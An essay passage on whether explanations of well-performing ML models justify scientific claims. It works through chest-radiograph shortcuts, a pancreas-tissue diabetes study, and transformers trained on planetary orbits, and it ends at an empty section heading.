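Models that answer written questions about radiographs can do well without using the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight systems and then repeated them with another patient's radiograph. One medical model answered yes every time. Four systems used the image, but when the correct answer for the new radiograph was the opposite, they changed only 48% to 60% of the answers they had got right. A language model that received no images scored 55.3%, more than two of the five systems that received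 both image and question. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that a small text-only model, trained on the questions and answers without the images, outscored radiologists and the leading multimodal systems on a chest radiology benchmark.

### Why two good scores don't add up

DeGrave and colleagues used explanations to expose bad models. Scientists also explain models that predict well, in the hope of learning how the phenomenon works. Oh and Jin argue that a reliable model b and a faithful explanation e are not enough to justify this inference, however high both scores are. They do allow an explanation to suggest how the phenomenon could possibly work, provided other evidence supports taking the suggestion seriously.

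A faithful explanation e describes what the model b computes, and a reliable b gives us some reason to trust its predictions. But the scientist wants a claim about the structure of the world w, by which Oh and Jin mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organization. Neither fidelity nor reliability measures that structure, so they argue that we cannot learn it from any combination of the two scores.

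The COVID-19 networks are the first of three cases, each harder to detect than the one before. Their shortcut failed at new hospitals, and the researchers could recognize it as a shortcut because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

In the second case, the shortcut holds in every population anyone can test. Suppose sick patients' shoulders are always high in the frame and healthy patients' shoulders always low. One model predicts disease from the lungs and another predicts it from the shoulders.

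| Patient | Lungs | Shoulders | Model that reads lungs | Model that reads shoulders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, usual position | clouded | high | sick | sick |
| Healthy, usual position | clear | low | healthy | healthy |
| Sick, positioned like a healthy patient | clouded | low | sick | healthy |

Hospitals supply only the first two kinds of patient. Both models are right about all of these patients, so their test results are identical. Adding another hospital either makes the shortcut fail, which is the first case again, or adds more patients like those in the first two rows. A patient of the third kind would distinguish the models, but someone has to seek out or create that case, by finding a ward that positions everyone in the same way or by editing an image. Either method requires some knowledge of the disease or of where the correlation fails.

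Faithful explanations would still distinguish these two models, because one map would highlight the lungs and the other the shoulders. Neither map would show which feature belongs to the disease, so this doesn't refute Oh and Jin. But with these maps, the researchers would lack only knowledge about the disease, and radiologists already knew enough about COVID-19 to rule out shoulders. If nobody understood the disease, researchers could mistake a highlighted shoulder for a discovery.

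In the third case, b uses no shortcut and agrees with the phenomenon on every input. Suppose a patient is ill whenever at least one lung is infected, and an infected lung always looks clouded. One model checks each lung and reports illness if either is clouded. Another gives each lung a 1 if it is clear and a 0 if it is clouded, multiplies the two numbers, and reports illness if the product is 0. The models agree on every patient, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation, but nothing in the body corresponds to the multiplication. A scientist who had the first model and took its explanation for an account of the disease would believe something true. Oh and Jin say this would be luck, because a scientist who did the same with the second model, which scores equally well, would believe something false.

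### How much the scores can still count for

Oh and Jin hold that credentials can't justify a true belief if they would be just as good were the belief false. Read strictly, this principle would rule out a lot of ordinary evidence. A positive test for a disease supports a diagnosis even though healthy people sometimes test positive, because positive results are more common among sick people.

The same reasoning can apply to networks. Suppose 3 of every 30 trained networks rely on real signs of disease and the other 27 rely on shortcuts. If all 3 pass a test at new hospitals, along with 9 of the 27, then 3 of the 12 networks that pass rely on real signs. Passing the test therefore raises the probability that a network relies on real signs from 10% to 25%. If all 27 shortcut networks pass too, the probability stays at 10%.

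So a good score can be evidence about whether b uses the right features. The strength of that evidence depends on how often networks with shortcuts get the same score, which we can't learn from the one network we are testing. Oh and Jin are right that the two scores alone don't justify a claim about structure, but someone who knows how such networks usually turn out can learn something from the scores.

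### Two replies

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (Durán, 2023) applies it to machine learning. On this view, if an algorithm is reliable, we are justified in believing its output without showing how it works inside. Durán (2025) extends this to algorithms in many scientific disciplines.

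Oh and Jin accept the view for predictions. A doctor who only wants to know whether a patient has COVID-19 can rely on b's record. They reject it for claims about mechanism, since a record of correct diagnoses doesn't show how the disease produces its signs. A reliabilist could agree, because b's record supports the output "this patient is sick", and "high shoulders are a sign of sickness" isn't one of b's outputs.

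The range over which b is reliable is a harder problem for reliabilism. The COVID-19 networks performed very well on images from familiar sources and poorly on others. The network that reads shoulders has a perfect record everywhere, but it would start to fail as soon as a hospital changed how it positions patients. Doctors who knew what b relied on could predict this failure, so a faithful explanation is useful even to someone who cares only about predictions.

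Another reply is to build causal knowledge into the model from the start, so that it can only represent the kind of structure the phenomenon has. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes one attempt, a chest radiograph classifier that uses a structural causal model to adjust for confounders. A faithful explanation of such a model might also describe the disease.

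Oh and Jin grant that it might, but say the structure came from the people who built the model, not from its reliability or the explanation's fidelity. They add that a constraint determines only part of how a model computes its answer. A network forced to judge each lung separately before combining the results could no longer use the shoulders, but it could still multiply the two results. To rule that out, we would have to specify every step by hand, which would leave nothing to discover.

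That is too pessimistic about cases between a rough outline and a complete specification. If we assume, in the town with the barometer, that air pressure affects rain and that the two have no common cause, we can infer from the weather records that each hectopascal of falling pressure adds half a millimeter of rain. The assumptions don't specify that number, but without them we could infer only a correlation from the records. We can therefore learn something new about w from a constrained model, although we should believe it only as far as we believe the constraint.

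### Predicting what interventions do

In Oh and Jin's cases, b predicts outcomes for patients as they are. We could also require it to predict correctly what happens after an intervention. Oh and Jin count interventions on the phenomenon as evidence from outside b and e, but we can also treat them as a stricter test of b's reliability. A higher score on that test is some evidence about structure.

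The interventions have to be on w. Swapping a marker or adding an artificial lung mass changes b's input but not any patient's lungs, so these tests answer the model-model question. For the two models in the table, a hospital could instead choose each patient's position by tossing a coin. The model that uses the lungs would still be right every time, while the one that uses the shoulders would be right half the time and its AUC would fall to 0.5. The hospital could do this without a theory of the disease. It would only need to suspect that position might matter, and a saliency map could raise that suspicion.

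The runners show how much such a test can establish. Observing them could not separate the three possible worlds, but the worlds differ in what interventions do:

| World | Change in fitness after one more unit of training | Change in training after one more unit of fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces fitness | 0.8 | 0 |
| Fitness produces training | 0 | 0.8 |
| A common cause produces both | 0 | 0 |

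If b predicts both changes correctly, we know which of the three worlds we are in. Even a lookup table would be enough, because we would read the causal claim from b's predictions and not from its inner workings. Oh and Jin count causal organization as part of structure, so their claim that no increase in reliability can close the gap is true for predictions about cases we observe without intervening, but too strong for predictions about interventions.

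Some of the gap remains. Training could improve fitness through the heart or through the muscles, and we can't tell which by intervening only on training and fitness. We could intervene on the heart and the muscles as well, but there will always be finer steps that nobody can yet measure or change. Correct predictions for groups also don't determine what would happen to an individual. In the example of the loan applicant's raise, two sets of equations fitted the same randomized experiment but gave different predictions for one person.

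The stricter test also takes more work, because it requires enough interventions to check the predictions, and b may still fail on one that nobody has tried. Doctors can't infect people at random, though they can randomize treatments and patients' positions. Even the model that reads lungs would fail some of these tests. If a drug cleared the clouding without curing the infection, the model would classify the patient as healthy, and so would a radiologist who saw only the image.

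## Pancreas tissue and the use of explanations as hypotheses

The radiograph studies explained networks to find out whether people should trust them. By contrast, Klein, Ziegler and colleagues (2026) hoped to learn from a network how pancreas tissue differs in type 2 diabetes. In *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*, they trained the network to recognize the disease in slices of human pancreas, although a blood test can already diagnose it.

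People with type 2 diabetes respond poorly to the hormone insulin and release too little of it. Insulin comes from beta cells in the pancreas. These cells sit in small clusters called islets, together with alpha and delta cells that make other hormones. Earlier studies linked the disease to changes such as scarring and a loss of beta cells, but researchers still dispute several of these findings. A pathologist can't reliably tell from a slice of pancreas whether the donor had diabetes. If a network can, it must be using differences in the images that pathologists have missed or can't combine by eye.

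### A hundred donors

The tissue came from 100 people who had pancreatic surgery in Tübingen or Dresden, 35 of them with type 2 diabetes. Most earlier studies had relied on organs from people who had died. Klein and colleagues used antibodies to stain blood vessels, fat cells, nerve fibers and the three kinds of islet cell. For each patient, they made six images with one marker each and two fluorescence images, each combining three markers with a dye for cell nuclei.

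These images are too large for a network to process whole, so the researchers cut them into squares about a tenth of a millimeter wide. A network already trained on everyday photographs turned each square into a list of numbers. A second network gave each square an attention score, averaged the lists using the scores as weights, and produced a probability of diabetes from the average. The two networks together are b. The researchers developed b on images from 75 donors and tested it on images from the other 25.

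Among the single-marker images, those of nerve fibers gave the highest AUC, 0.895, while those of each of the three islet hormones gave 0.842. The best result overall, 0.956, came from the fluorescence images of alpha cells, delta cells and nerve fibers. This surprised the researchers because beta cells are central to the disease and these images have no insulin marker.

The ranking of markers is based on few people. The published AUCs are consistent with a test group of 6 donors with diabetes and 19 without, or 114 pairs with one donor from each group. The best model would then have ranked 109 pairs correctly and the nerve-fiber model 102. Each donor with diabetes appears in 19 pairs, so one unusual donor could account for the difference. Klein and colleagues report a highly significant gap between the two sets of fluorescence images, but they compared 15 training runs on the same 25 people.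 The gap therefore doesn't depend on how they split the training data, but it might not hold for other donors.

### From heatmaps to measurements

Klein and colleagues explained b with maps of the attention scores and, within the highest-scoring squares, with several methods that attribute its output to individual pixels. These repeatedly highlighted islets, fat cells, connective tissue and nerve fibers. As the researchers say, such maps show which regions are important to b but not why. The maps were also inconsistent about fat, which received more attention for donors without diabetes in the single-marker images of fat cells, but more for donors with diabetes in the fluorescence images.

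They therefore measured the structures themselves. They labeled 44 of the 600 single-marker images by drawing short lines inside islets, fat, connective tissue and other areas, and trained another network on these labels to mark the structures in all 600. They then calculated their areas, numbers and distances. This moved them from b to w, because the size of a fat cluster is a fact about the tissue, regardless of how b uses it.

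They then fitted a regression for diabetes that also included sex, age, body mass index, malignant tumors and chronic pancreatitis (long-term inflammation of the pancreas), and allowed for differences between the hospitals. The third column of the table shows how the odds of diabetes change with an increase of one standard deviation if the other variables stay the same.

| Trait | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | p |
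|---|---|---|---|
| Area of connective tissue | 0.524 | 1.69 | < 0.001 |
| Area of fat clusters | 0.266 | 1.30 | 0.035 |
| Number of fat clusters | −0.401 | 0.67 | 0.011 |
| Distance from islets to nearest fat cell | −0.633 | 0.53 | 0.007 |
| Area of islets | −0.237 | 0.79 | 0.216 |
| Number of islets | 0.088 | 1.09 | 0.404 |

These p-values are probably too small. The regression has 600 rows for 100 people, and treats six images of one pancreas as if they came from six people. If a donor's six images gave identical measurements, the correct standard errors would be about 2.4 (√6) times as large. No trait would then be significant, and even connective tissue would have a p-value of about 0.08. Neighboring slices are similar but not identical, so the correct standard errors are somewhere between the reported ones and these larger ones. Klein and colleagues explain that they couldn't add a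 term for each person because a person's diabetes status is the same in all six images. Averaging each person's images first would have avoided the problem. In their analysis of the fluorescence images, which had one row per person, no tissue trait was significantly related to diabetes, though that analysis had less data and no measure of connective tissue.

A second weakness is that the traits were identified and tested in the same donors. Suppose that fat clusters were larger in the 35 donors with diabetes only by chance. Then b would have learned to use them, and the maps would have highlighted them. The regression would also have confirmed their association with diabetes, and only a test on new donors could show that it was due to chance.

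Klein and colleagues describe their results as a foundation for further research that refines several hypotheses, but some of their claims go further. The abstract lists smaller islets among the changes in diabetes. A simple comparison showed this difference, but it was no longer significant in the regression. They also propose that fat cells and nerves "play a central role in islet dysfunction." The evidence for nerves is b's accuracy and the maps, but the antibody that marks nerve fibers also faintly marks islet cells, so b may have been using either the fibers or the cells.

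The findings on fat are mixed. Donors with larger fat clusters were more likely to have diabetes but released more insulin, while donors with more clusters were less likely to have diabetes but released less insulin. Klein and colleagues suggest that a large number of clusters means fat has spread close to the islets, where it could do harm. That would explain the lower insulin release but not the lower odds of diabetes. Clusters were also larger in people who had lived with diabetes longer. They read this as a sign that fat contributes to the disease, but we would see the same pattern if years of diabetes led to more fat.

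### Link uncertainty

Nobody can follow how b combines thousands of squares into one probability. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that a lack of scientific evidence connecting such a model to a phenomenon keeps scientists from using the model to understand the phenomenon more than this opacity does. She calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty".

She starts with a model by the economist Thomas Schelling that anyone can run by hand. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest free square whenever more than 70% of its neighbors were of the other kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. This is a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about. In this case, mild preferences alone could divide a city, without any racist institutions. A how-actually explanation is an account of how it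 does come about, which requires evidence that real people move for this reason. Limited evidence of this came only in the 1990s, many years after the model. People could then learn more about cities from the model, although they had understood its workings equally well before.

Sullivan then compares neural networks that are about equally opaque. One recognizes melanoma in photographs of skin. Doctors already decide which moles to biopsy by looking at them, and there is a lot of research on why appearance matters, so the link between appearance and melanoma is well supported, at least for the white patients who supplied most of the photographs. Another network guesses sexual orientation from pictures on dating sites. Shown five photographs of each person, it could tell which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and which of two women 83% of the time. Its makers took this as support for a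 theory that hormones before birth shape both orientation and facial features. But many of the features the network used were grooming and how people pose for a profile picture, which have nothing to do with those hormones, and other research counts against the theory.

A third network, Deep Patient, falls in between. It predicted 78 diseases from medical records but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had a test is weak evidence of the disease. If so, the network was partly using doctors' decisions to order tests as a proxy for disease.

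The pancreas study also falls in between, and the evidence differs from feature to feature. Earlier studies had found scarring in the pancreas of people with diabetes, and a Japanese study had found that pancreatic fat predicts later diabetes in lean people. Much less evidence connects b's best result, the one without an insulin marker, to anything known about the disease. It may therefore be more useful to ask about the link for each feature than for b as a whole.

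Link uncertainty and opacity are also harder to separate than the comparison suggests. Critics could object to the face network because they knew it used grooming, which is a fact about b. In a later paper, Sullivan says that a model's inner details matter less than the higher-level features it relies on. This seems right, but it means that e must be correct about those features before anyone can look for evidence on the link.

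Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks the comparison with Schelling is misleading because Schelling invented his board, whereas machine-learning models have an empirical basis. On Jensen's view, scientists face "mechanism uncertainty", meaning they don't know the causal mechanism behind the dependence that b has found. This describes the connective tissue case well, if the association holds up in new donors. It describes the COVID-19 networks less well, because they had found a difference between image sources, and its link to the disease failed at the next hospital. Both kinds of uncertainty can be present, and it makes sense to address link uncertainty first.

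### From a trait to a possible cause

Oh and Jin cite the pancreas study as an example of researchers using a model for insight into a phenomenon. They distinguish a strong reading of such work, on which an explanation of b describes how the phenomenon actually works, from a weak reading, on which it is a candidate to investigate. They reject the strong reading when it rests only on b's reliability and e's fidelity, for the reasons they gave about radiographs. They add that even a candidate must fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or be open to an empirical test. The last condition is weak, since almost anything one can measure in a slice of tissue meets it.

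By that standard, most of what Klein and colleagues report fits the weak reading, but the proposal about fat and nerves comes closer to the strong one.

However, a highlighted trait is not a how-possibly explanation until it is joined to a possible mechanism. "People with diabetes have more connective tissue" describes no way for one to produce the other. Klein and colleagues do suggest a mechanism for fat, in which fat cells may release substances that impair nearby islets, but they took it from earlier laboratory work, and nothing in b represents it. According to *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026), physicists also need information from beyond a model to connect its behavior to causal mechanisms.

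Usually several mechanisms fit the same measurements. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of miasma, the old theory that bad air causes disease. Foul smells did predict outbreaks, and cleaning up cities often improved health, so both miasma theory and germ theory fitted the everyday evidence. More observations of the same kind would not have decided between them. McCormick wants anyone who claims to have found a mechanism to do at least one of the following: state the assumptions that single it out, run a test for which the rival mechanisms predict different results, or report which rivals have not been ruled out.

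At least three hypotheses could explain the link between connective tissue and diabetes. Scarring may damage the islets, diabetes may cause scarring, or a mild, undiagnosed inflammation may cause both. If scarring damages the islets, a drug that reduces it should improve insulin release. If diabetes causes the scarring, better control of blood sugar should slow it down. If inflammation causes both, neither treatment would necessarily have these effects. Training a network on more slices of the same kind would not help decide among these hypotheses.

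### What a model can estimate about the data

The regression on tissue traits does not use b, which only helped the researchers decide what to measure. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, König and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to learn about w from b itself and to say how uncertain the result is.

They separate this from auditing. An auditor distrusts b, and may want to know what a single artificial neuron does or how b handles inputs that could never occur. A scientist who wants to learn from b needs properties of b that correspond to something in w. In a simple model, each number does. With records from Portuguese schools, Freiesleben and colleagues predict a student's math grade, on a scale from 0 to 20, from the grade in Portuguese:

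math = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese − 12.55)

Here 12.55 is the average grade in Portuguese, 10.46 is the predicted math grade of a student with that average, and 0.77 is the strength of the association. A neural network that uses all the recorded attributes lowers the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but only the network as a whole represents something, not its individual weights.

What it represents depends on how people train it. The model with the smallest possible squared error is

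m(x) = E[Y | X = x]

or the average outcome among cases with features x. b approximates m. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that b can help with a question only if somebody could compute the answer from m together with knowledge of how the features are distributed. Suppose the question is which math grade to expect from a student with a certain grade in Portuguese, X_p. Since m also uses the other attributes, we have to average over them:

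E[Y | X_p] = E[m(X) | X_p]

The average on the right covers only students with that Portuguese grade, as under the observational rule for Shapley values. In practice, we replace m with b and average its predictions for the students in the data. Similar calculations show how much worse the predictions get without a feature, or a feature's fair share of a prediction. Methods that feed b unrealistic combinations of feature values are fine for an audit but unsuitable here.

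The result can be off for two reasons: b differs from m (model error), and the average covers a limited number of students (estimation error). Researchers can gauge both by repeating the calculation with resampled data and retrained models. In the school example, the answer was precise for Portuguese grades from 8 to 17 and very uncertain outside that range, where there were few students. Most of the uncertainty came from model error. The calculation assumes that training would arrive at m on average, and Freiesleben and colleagues admit that nobody can test this.

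Even a perfect answer is an association, because m captures only how the features predict the outcome when nobody intervenes. For example, b predicts the runners' scores from fitness alone. In all three worlds, runners who train one unit more than average have an average score of 0.8, but extra training raises a runner's score only where training produces fitness.

We could also set everyone's training to 1, leave their fitness as it is, and average b's outputs, which gives 0. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that this second kind of average equals the causal effect if the other features meet the back-door criterion. None of them may be an effect of the feature we set, and together they must block every path by which a common cause links that feature to the outcome. If fitness produces training, or a common cause produces both, fitness meets the criterion and 0 is correct. If training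 produces fitness, the first requirement fails and 0 is wrong. We can get either number from the same b, so we need a causal assumption to know which one to use.

Images are an open problem for this approach because scientists ask about islets, while b's inputs are pixels, and translating one into the other is difficult. Klein and colleagues solved this with their segmentation network, after which they no longer needed b. Freiesleben and colleagues would probably agree with dropping b. They recommend using a model when features are easy to collect but outcomes are hard to get, and here the researchers already knew who had diabetes.

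### Distortions that a hypothesis can survive

If researchers will use new measurements to decide whether a trait differs between sick and healthy people, the explanation e can be wrong about the model b in several ways without doing much harm. The explanation may exaggerate how much a trait adds to the model's output, or ignore how two traits interact. If it highlights a structure that b hardly uses, the researchers waste a measurement.

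Too many wasted measurements do become a problem. Suppose a test on new donors detects 80% of real differences and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. If half the traits on the list are real, 94% of the confirmed ones will be real. If only one in twenty is real, the figure drops to 46%.

Other distortions would lead researchers to the wrong experiment. A map that highlights islets shows a location, but an experimenter needs to know which property of the islets to change. In Klein and colleagues' regression, neither the size nor the number of islets was significantly related to diabetes. But b may have used another property, such as the arrangement of alpha and delta cells, and a researcher who concluded from the regression that islets don't matter would stop studying them too early.

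Some maps can't show that something is missing. One of the methods in the study, Integrated Gradients, compares each pixel with a black one. The credit of pixel j is

(xⱼ − 0) × (average sensitivity of b to pixel j)

so a black pixel gets none, however much b's output depends on it. In a fluorescence image, a place where beta cells have died is dark. The map would highlight the surviving cells, and a researcher might go looking for something wrong with them. The study also used Expected Gradients, which compares each image with many others and can give credit to dark areas.

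Leaving out a trait is usually worse than adding a wrong one, because nobody will measure a trait that isn't on the list. Even a faithful explanation e can leave out a trait that matters. When two traits rise and fall together, the model b may use only one of them, as in the leukemia simulation, where the model dropped some of the true causes. Explaining several networks that predict about equally well would make such omissions less likely.

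An explanation of b would be most misleading if it left out a characteristic of the donors. Donors with diabetes differed from the others in age, body weight, chronic pancreatitis and hospital, among other things. b's only input was tissue, but tissue can show age and inflammation. If b used scars to recognize chronic pancreatitis, "b relies on connective tissue" would be a correct explanation, but a drug against scarring could still fail to help people whose diabetes is unrelated to pancreatitis. Comparing donors of similar age and medical history would be a sensible check before a trial of such a drug. The idea about fat is easier to test, because a laboratory could grow islets from the same donor with and without pancreatic fat cells next to them and measure how much insulin they release.

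## Planetary orbits and models that predict without the law

Klein and colleagues had no correct account of the pancreas to compare their network with. For planets there is one. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict its position very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived these orbits from a force. The sun and a planet attract each other with

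F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a fixed number. Both men's models worked well for orbits, the researcher Keyon Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), but Newton's ideas also carried over to new tasks, such as working out the path of a cannonball. We can therefore train a network b on orbits and check whether it represents the planets (w) in Newton's way.

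### Good orbits and bad forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on simulated solar systems. Each system had one star and up to ten planets. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another because it is usually small. The model had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million sequences to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. At 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

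The researchers then fine-tuned b, training it further to predict the force on a planet. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and b predicted the rest poorly. A much simpler method did well with the same 1%. It used the true positions, velocities and masses to find the two most similar points with known forces, and predicted the force from those.

Next they fine-tuned b on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to look for the formula behind its predictions. Symbolic regression is a computer search through combinations of simple operations for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples, which they call galaxies.

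| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that b behaves as if it had a different law for each galaxy. That seems too strong, because the galaxies were random samples of 1,000 points from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. Each formula is an explanation e of b, and if five samples from one source give five unrelated formulas, probably none of them describes b well. The result still shows that b's predictions didn't follow Newton's law closely, since the same search recovered the law from the simpler method's predictions in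 all five samples.

Unlike the simpler method, b wasn't given the planets' masses, but that doesn't seem to explain its failure. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which b can't infer from the positions because it hardly affects the orbit. But Vafa and colleagues gave b two true forces from every system they tested it on, which would let it infer the missing factor. In the test on our own solar system, they also scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which makes the masses irrelevant. When they trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses noticeably affect the motion, the search again returned a wrong formula, m₁/exp(r).

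They also tested three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without being told that these ten values were forces. Most of their estimates for the other moments were poor. Newton's law was certainly in their training text, so the problem here was recognizing where it applied. Newer models may do better.

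### What the inductive-bias test measures

Force is only one quantity, and Vafa and colleagues wanted a more general test. Anything that learns from a few examples has to guess about other cases, and its inductive bias is the kind of guess it tends to make. Someone who thinks in Newton's terms would expect two planets with the same position, velocity and mass, orbiting the same star, to move the same way from then on, whatever their earlier paths.

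The test is easiest to follow in a simpler world, which Vafa compares to a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves, and a network learns to predict the next call. Suppose there are five pads and the frog starts on the first. It ends up on the second pad whether it calls "right, right, left" or "stay, right".

The researchers give every pad a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network on 100 sequences of calls, each with the label of the pad where the frog ended up, and record its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this from the original network with new random labels, 100 times in all. If the network's predictions depend on the pad, the two sequences above will get the same label every time, while the labels for sequences that end on different pads will match only about half the time.

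This gives two scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The first measures how consistently a model treats the same pad, and the second measures how well it tells different pads apart. With five pads, a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top prediction for the next call was always a legal move. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

A planet's state varies continuously, so for orbits the researchers replaced the random labels with random weighted sums of the numbers that describe the state. They compared b with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

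This measures what b does after further training on a new task, not what it computes when it predicts orbits. A network could use something like a force to predict orbits without making it available for other tasks. Vafa also limits the scope, telling MIT that the question is whether these models have developed a world model so far, not whether they could.

The test also can't identify what b uses instead, because, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, someone has to propose a world model before testing for it. They had a good guess for networks trained on the board game Othello, whose training had required only legal moves. When they fine-tuned these networks to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

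For planets, a poor score may partly reflect the choice of description. If we know the star's mass, we can describe a planet's state by its position and velocity, or by its ellipse and its place on the ellipse. Both descriptions contain the same information, but states that are close in one can be far apart in the other. On a nearly circular orbit, a tiny change in velocity can move the point of closest approach to the other side of the star. A network that stored ellipses could therefore appear erratic in a test based on positions and velocities.

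### Kepler instead of Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why b had failed. They first blamed how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and b started training with an unrelated list of random numbers for every bin, so it had to learn from data that neighboring bins are close together. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's position from a weighted sum of the numbers in its list in the published network. The fit had an R² of only 0.86, and without accurate positions b can't compute r, let alone the force. Inaccurate positions can't be the whole explanation, because b predicted the next position extremely well. Liu and colleagues conceded that b might store positions in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

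They then trained new networks on a simpler dataset, in which each system had one planet and the star always had the same mass. These networks received coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew away. Adding noise to the inputs during training largely fixed this, and the networks then predicted better than the versions that used bins.

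Finally, they varied how many past positions a network could use. Newton's law needs only two. Write x for the planet's position measured from the star, as an arrow with a length r, and Δt for the time between observations. If Δt is short,

next x ≈ 2 × (current x) − (previous x) + a × Δt²

a = −GM × x/r³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The acceleration a, which depends on the star's mass M and the current position, bends the path toward the star.

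The researchers searched each network's internal values for weighted sums that matched either the force or the shape and direction of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | Best fit to the force (R²) | Best fit to the ellipse (R²) | Error in long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | larger |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | smaller |

A network given a long history of positions seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue it, as Kepler might have done, while a network given two positions represents something very close to Newton's force. The first network forecasts better, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the networks by accuracy would therefore favor the one that represents the force less precisely.

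Nothing in the data counts against that choice. Neither dataset includes planets pulling on one another, so every simulated orbit is an exact ellipse around its star. Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that several world models can be equally good when the only task is to predict orbits. People can predict where a ball will land by extending its curve, without solving Newton's equations.

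The network given two positions shows that transformers can represent the force, but the researchers chose the number two because they knew Newton's law. Two positions were also enough only because all their stars had the same mass. In the data that Vafa and colleagues used, the stars' masses differed by up to a factor of ten, so the same two positions could lead to different third ones. A good fit also shows only that information about the force is present in the network, not that the network uses it.

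In an earlier success, Lemos and colleagues trained a network on thirty years of real solar system data, then used symbolic regression to recover Newton's law of gravity from the network. Vafa and colleagues point out that Lemos's team had built Newton's laws of motion into the network. Those laws relate force to acceleration but don't determine how gravity weakens with distance, so the network still had to learn that relationship.

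Researchers still interpret the original result differently. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call it the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation, and conclude that predictive models often fail to acquire genuine mechanisms, however well people can interpret them. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, takes a middle position, arguing that deep learning networks in general often do track real regularities, but in locally reliable fragments that don't match the natural variables of the domain. This fits the orbit experiments fairly well, although an ellipse is a natural variable for a planet. What Vafa and colleagues found about their own network still stands, but it is much less clear that transformers or prediction as such are the cause, because changing the inputs and the length of the history changed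 what the networks represented.

### Knowing where an idealization fails

Newton's account of the planets is itself idealized. It treats a planet as a point with all its mass at the center. For a perfect sphere this gives exactly the right force everywhere outside it, and for other shapes we can calculate the error. Suppose a body of mass M consists of two equal lumps, each at a distance d from its center, and pulls on a small mass m farther out on the line through both lumps. If r is the distance from the center, the force is

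(GMm/2) × [1/(r − d)² + 1/(r + d)²] ≈ (GMm/r²) × (1 + 3d²/r²)

Treating the body as a point leaves out the term 3d²/r². When r is 100 times d, the true force is 0.03% larger than the formula for a point gives, and when r is 10 times d, it is 3% larger. When r is twice d, the approximation on the right no longer holds, and the full expression gives more than double the force from a point. We can calculate these errors before observing anything, because the law that applies to points also applies to the lumps.

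Newton's law also lets us calculate when Kepler's ellipses stop working. A planet with a thousandth of its star's mass, roughly Jupiter's share, pulls on a neighbor 0.1% as hard as the star does if both are equally far from the neighbor. If the planet is ten times closer than the star, that rises to 10%, and the neighbor's path doesn't stay close to an ellipse for long. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, the theory of gravity accounted for complex deviations of this kind.

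The design of the network that Vafa and colleagues trained sets a few of its limits. Its bins end at 50 times the distance from the earth to the sun, so it can't place a planet beyond that. Within this range, no equation relates its error to anything it leaves out. We can find out where it fails only by trying more orbits, and a test covers only the orbits someone thought to include.

A good explanation e can narrow the search. If "b continues an ellipse" is correct, we can combine it with what we know about w and should expect b to fail wherever orbits aren't ellipses. Liu mentions chaotic systems as a case where the geometric approach breaks down. But this inference is only as reliable as e, and b might stop fitting ellipses on orbits unlike those it trained on.

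A collision that suddenly changed a planet's velocity would show the difference between the two kinds of network. Once the network with two positions has received two observations from after the collision, it has everything Newton's law requires, and it should predict well if the new orbit resembles those in its training data. The network with 100 positions would probably predict poorly because its input still includes a long history from the old ellipse. "It continues the ellipse" can be a correct answer to the model-model question for that network, but we can't use it to predict what a push does to a planet.

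### Whether a network has to resemble the planets

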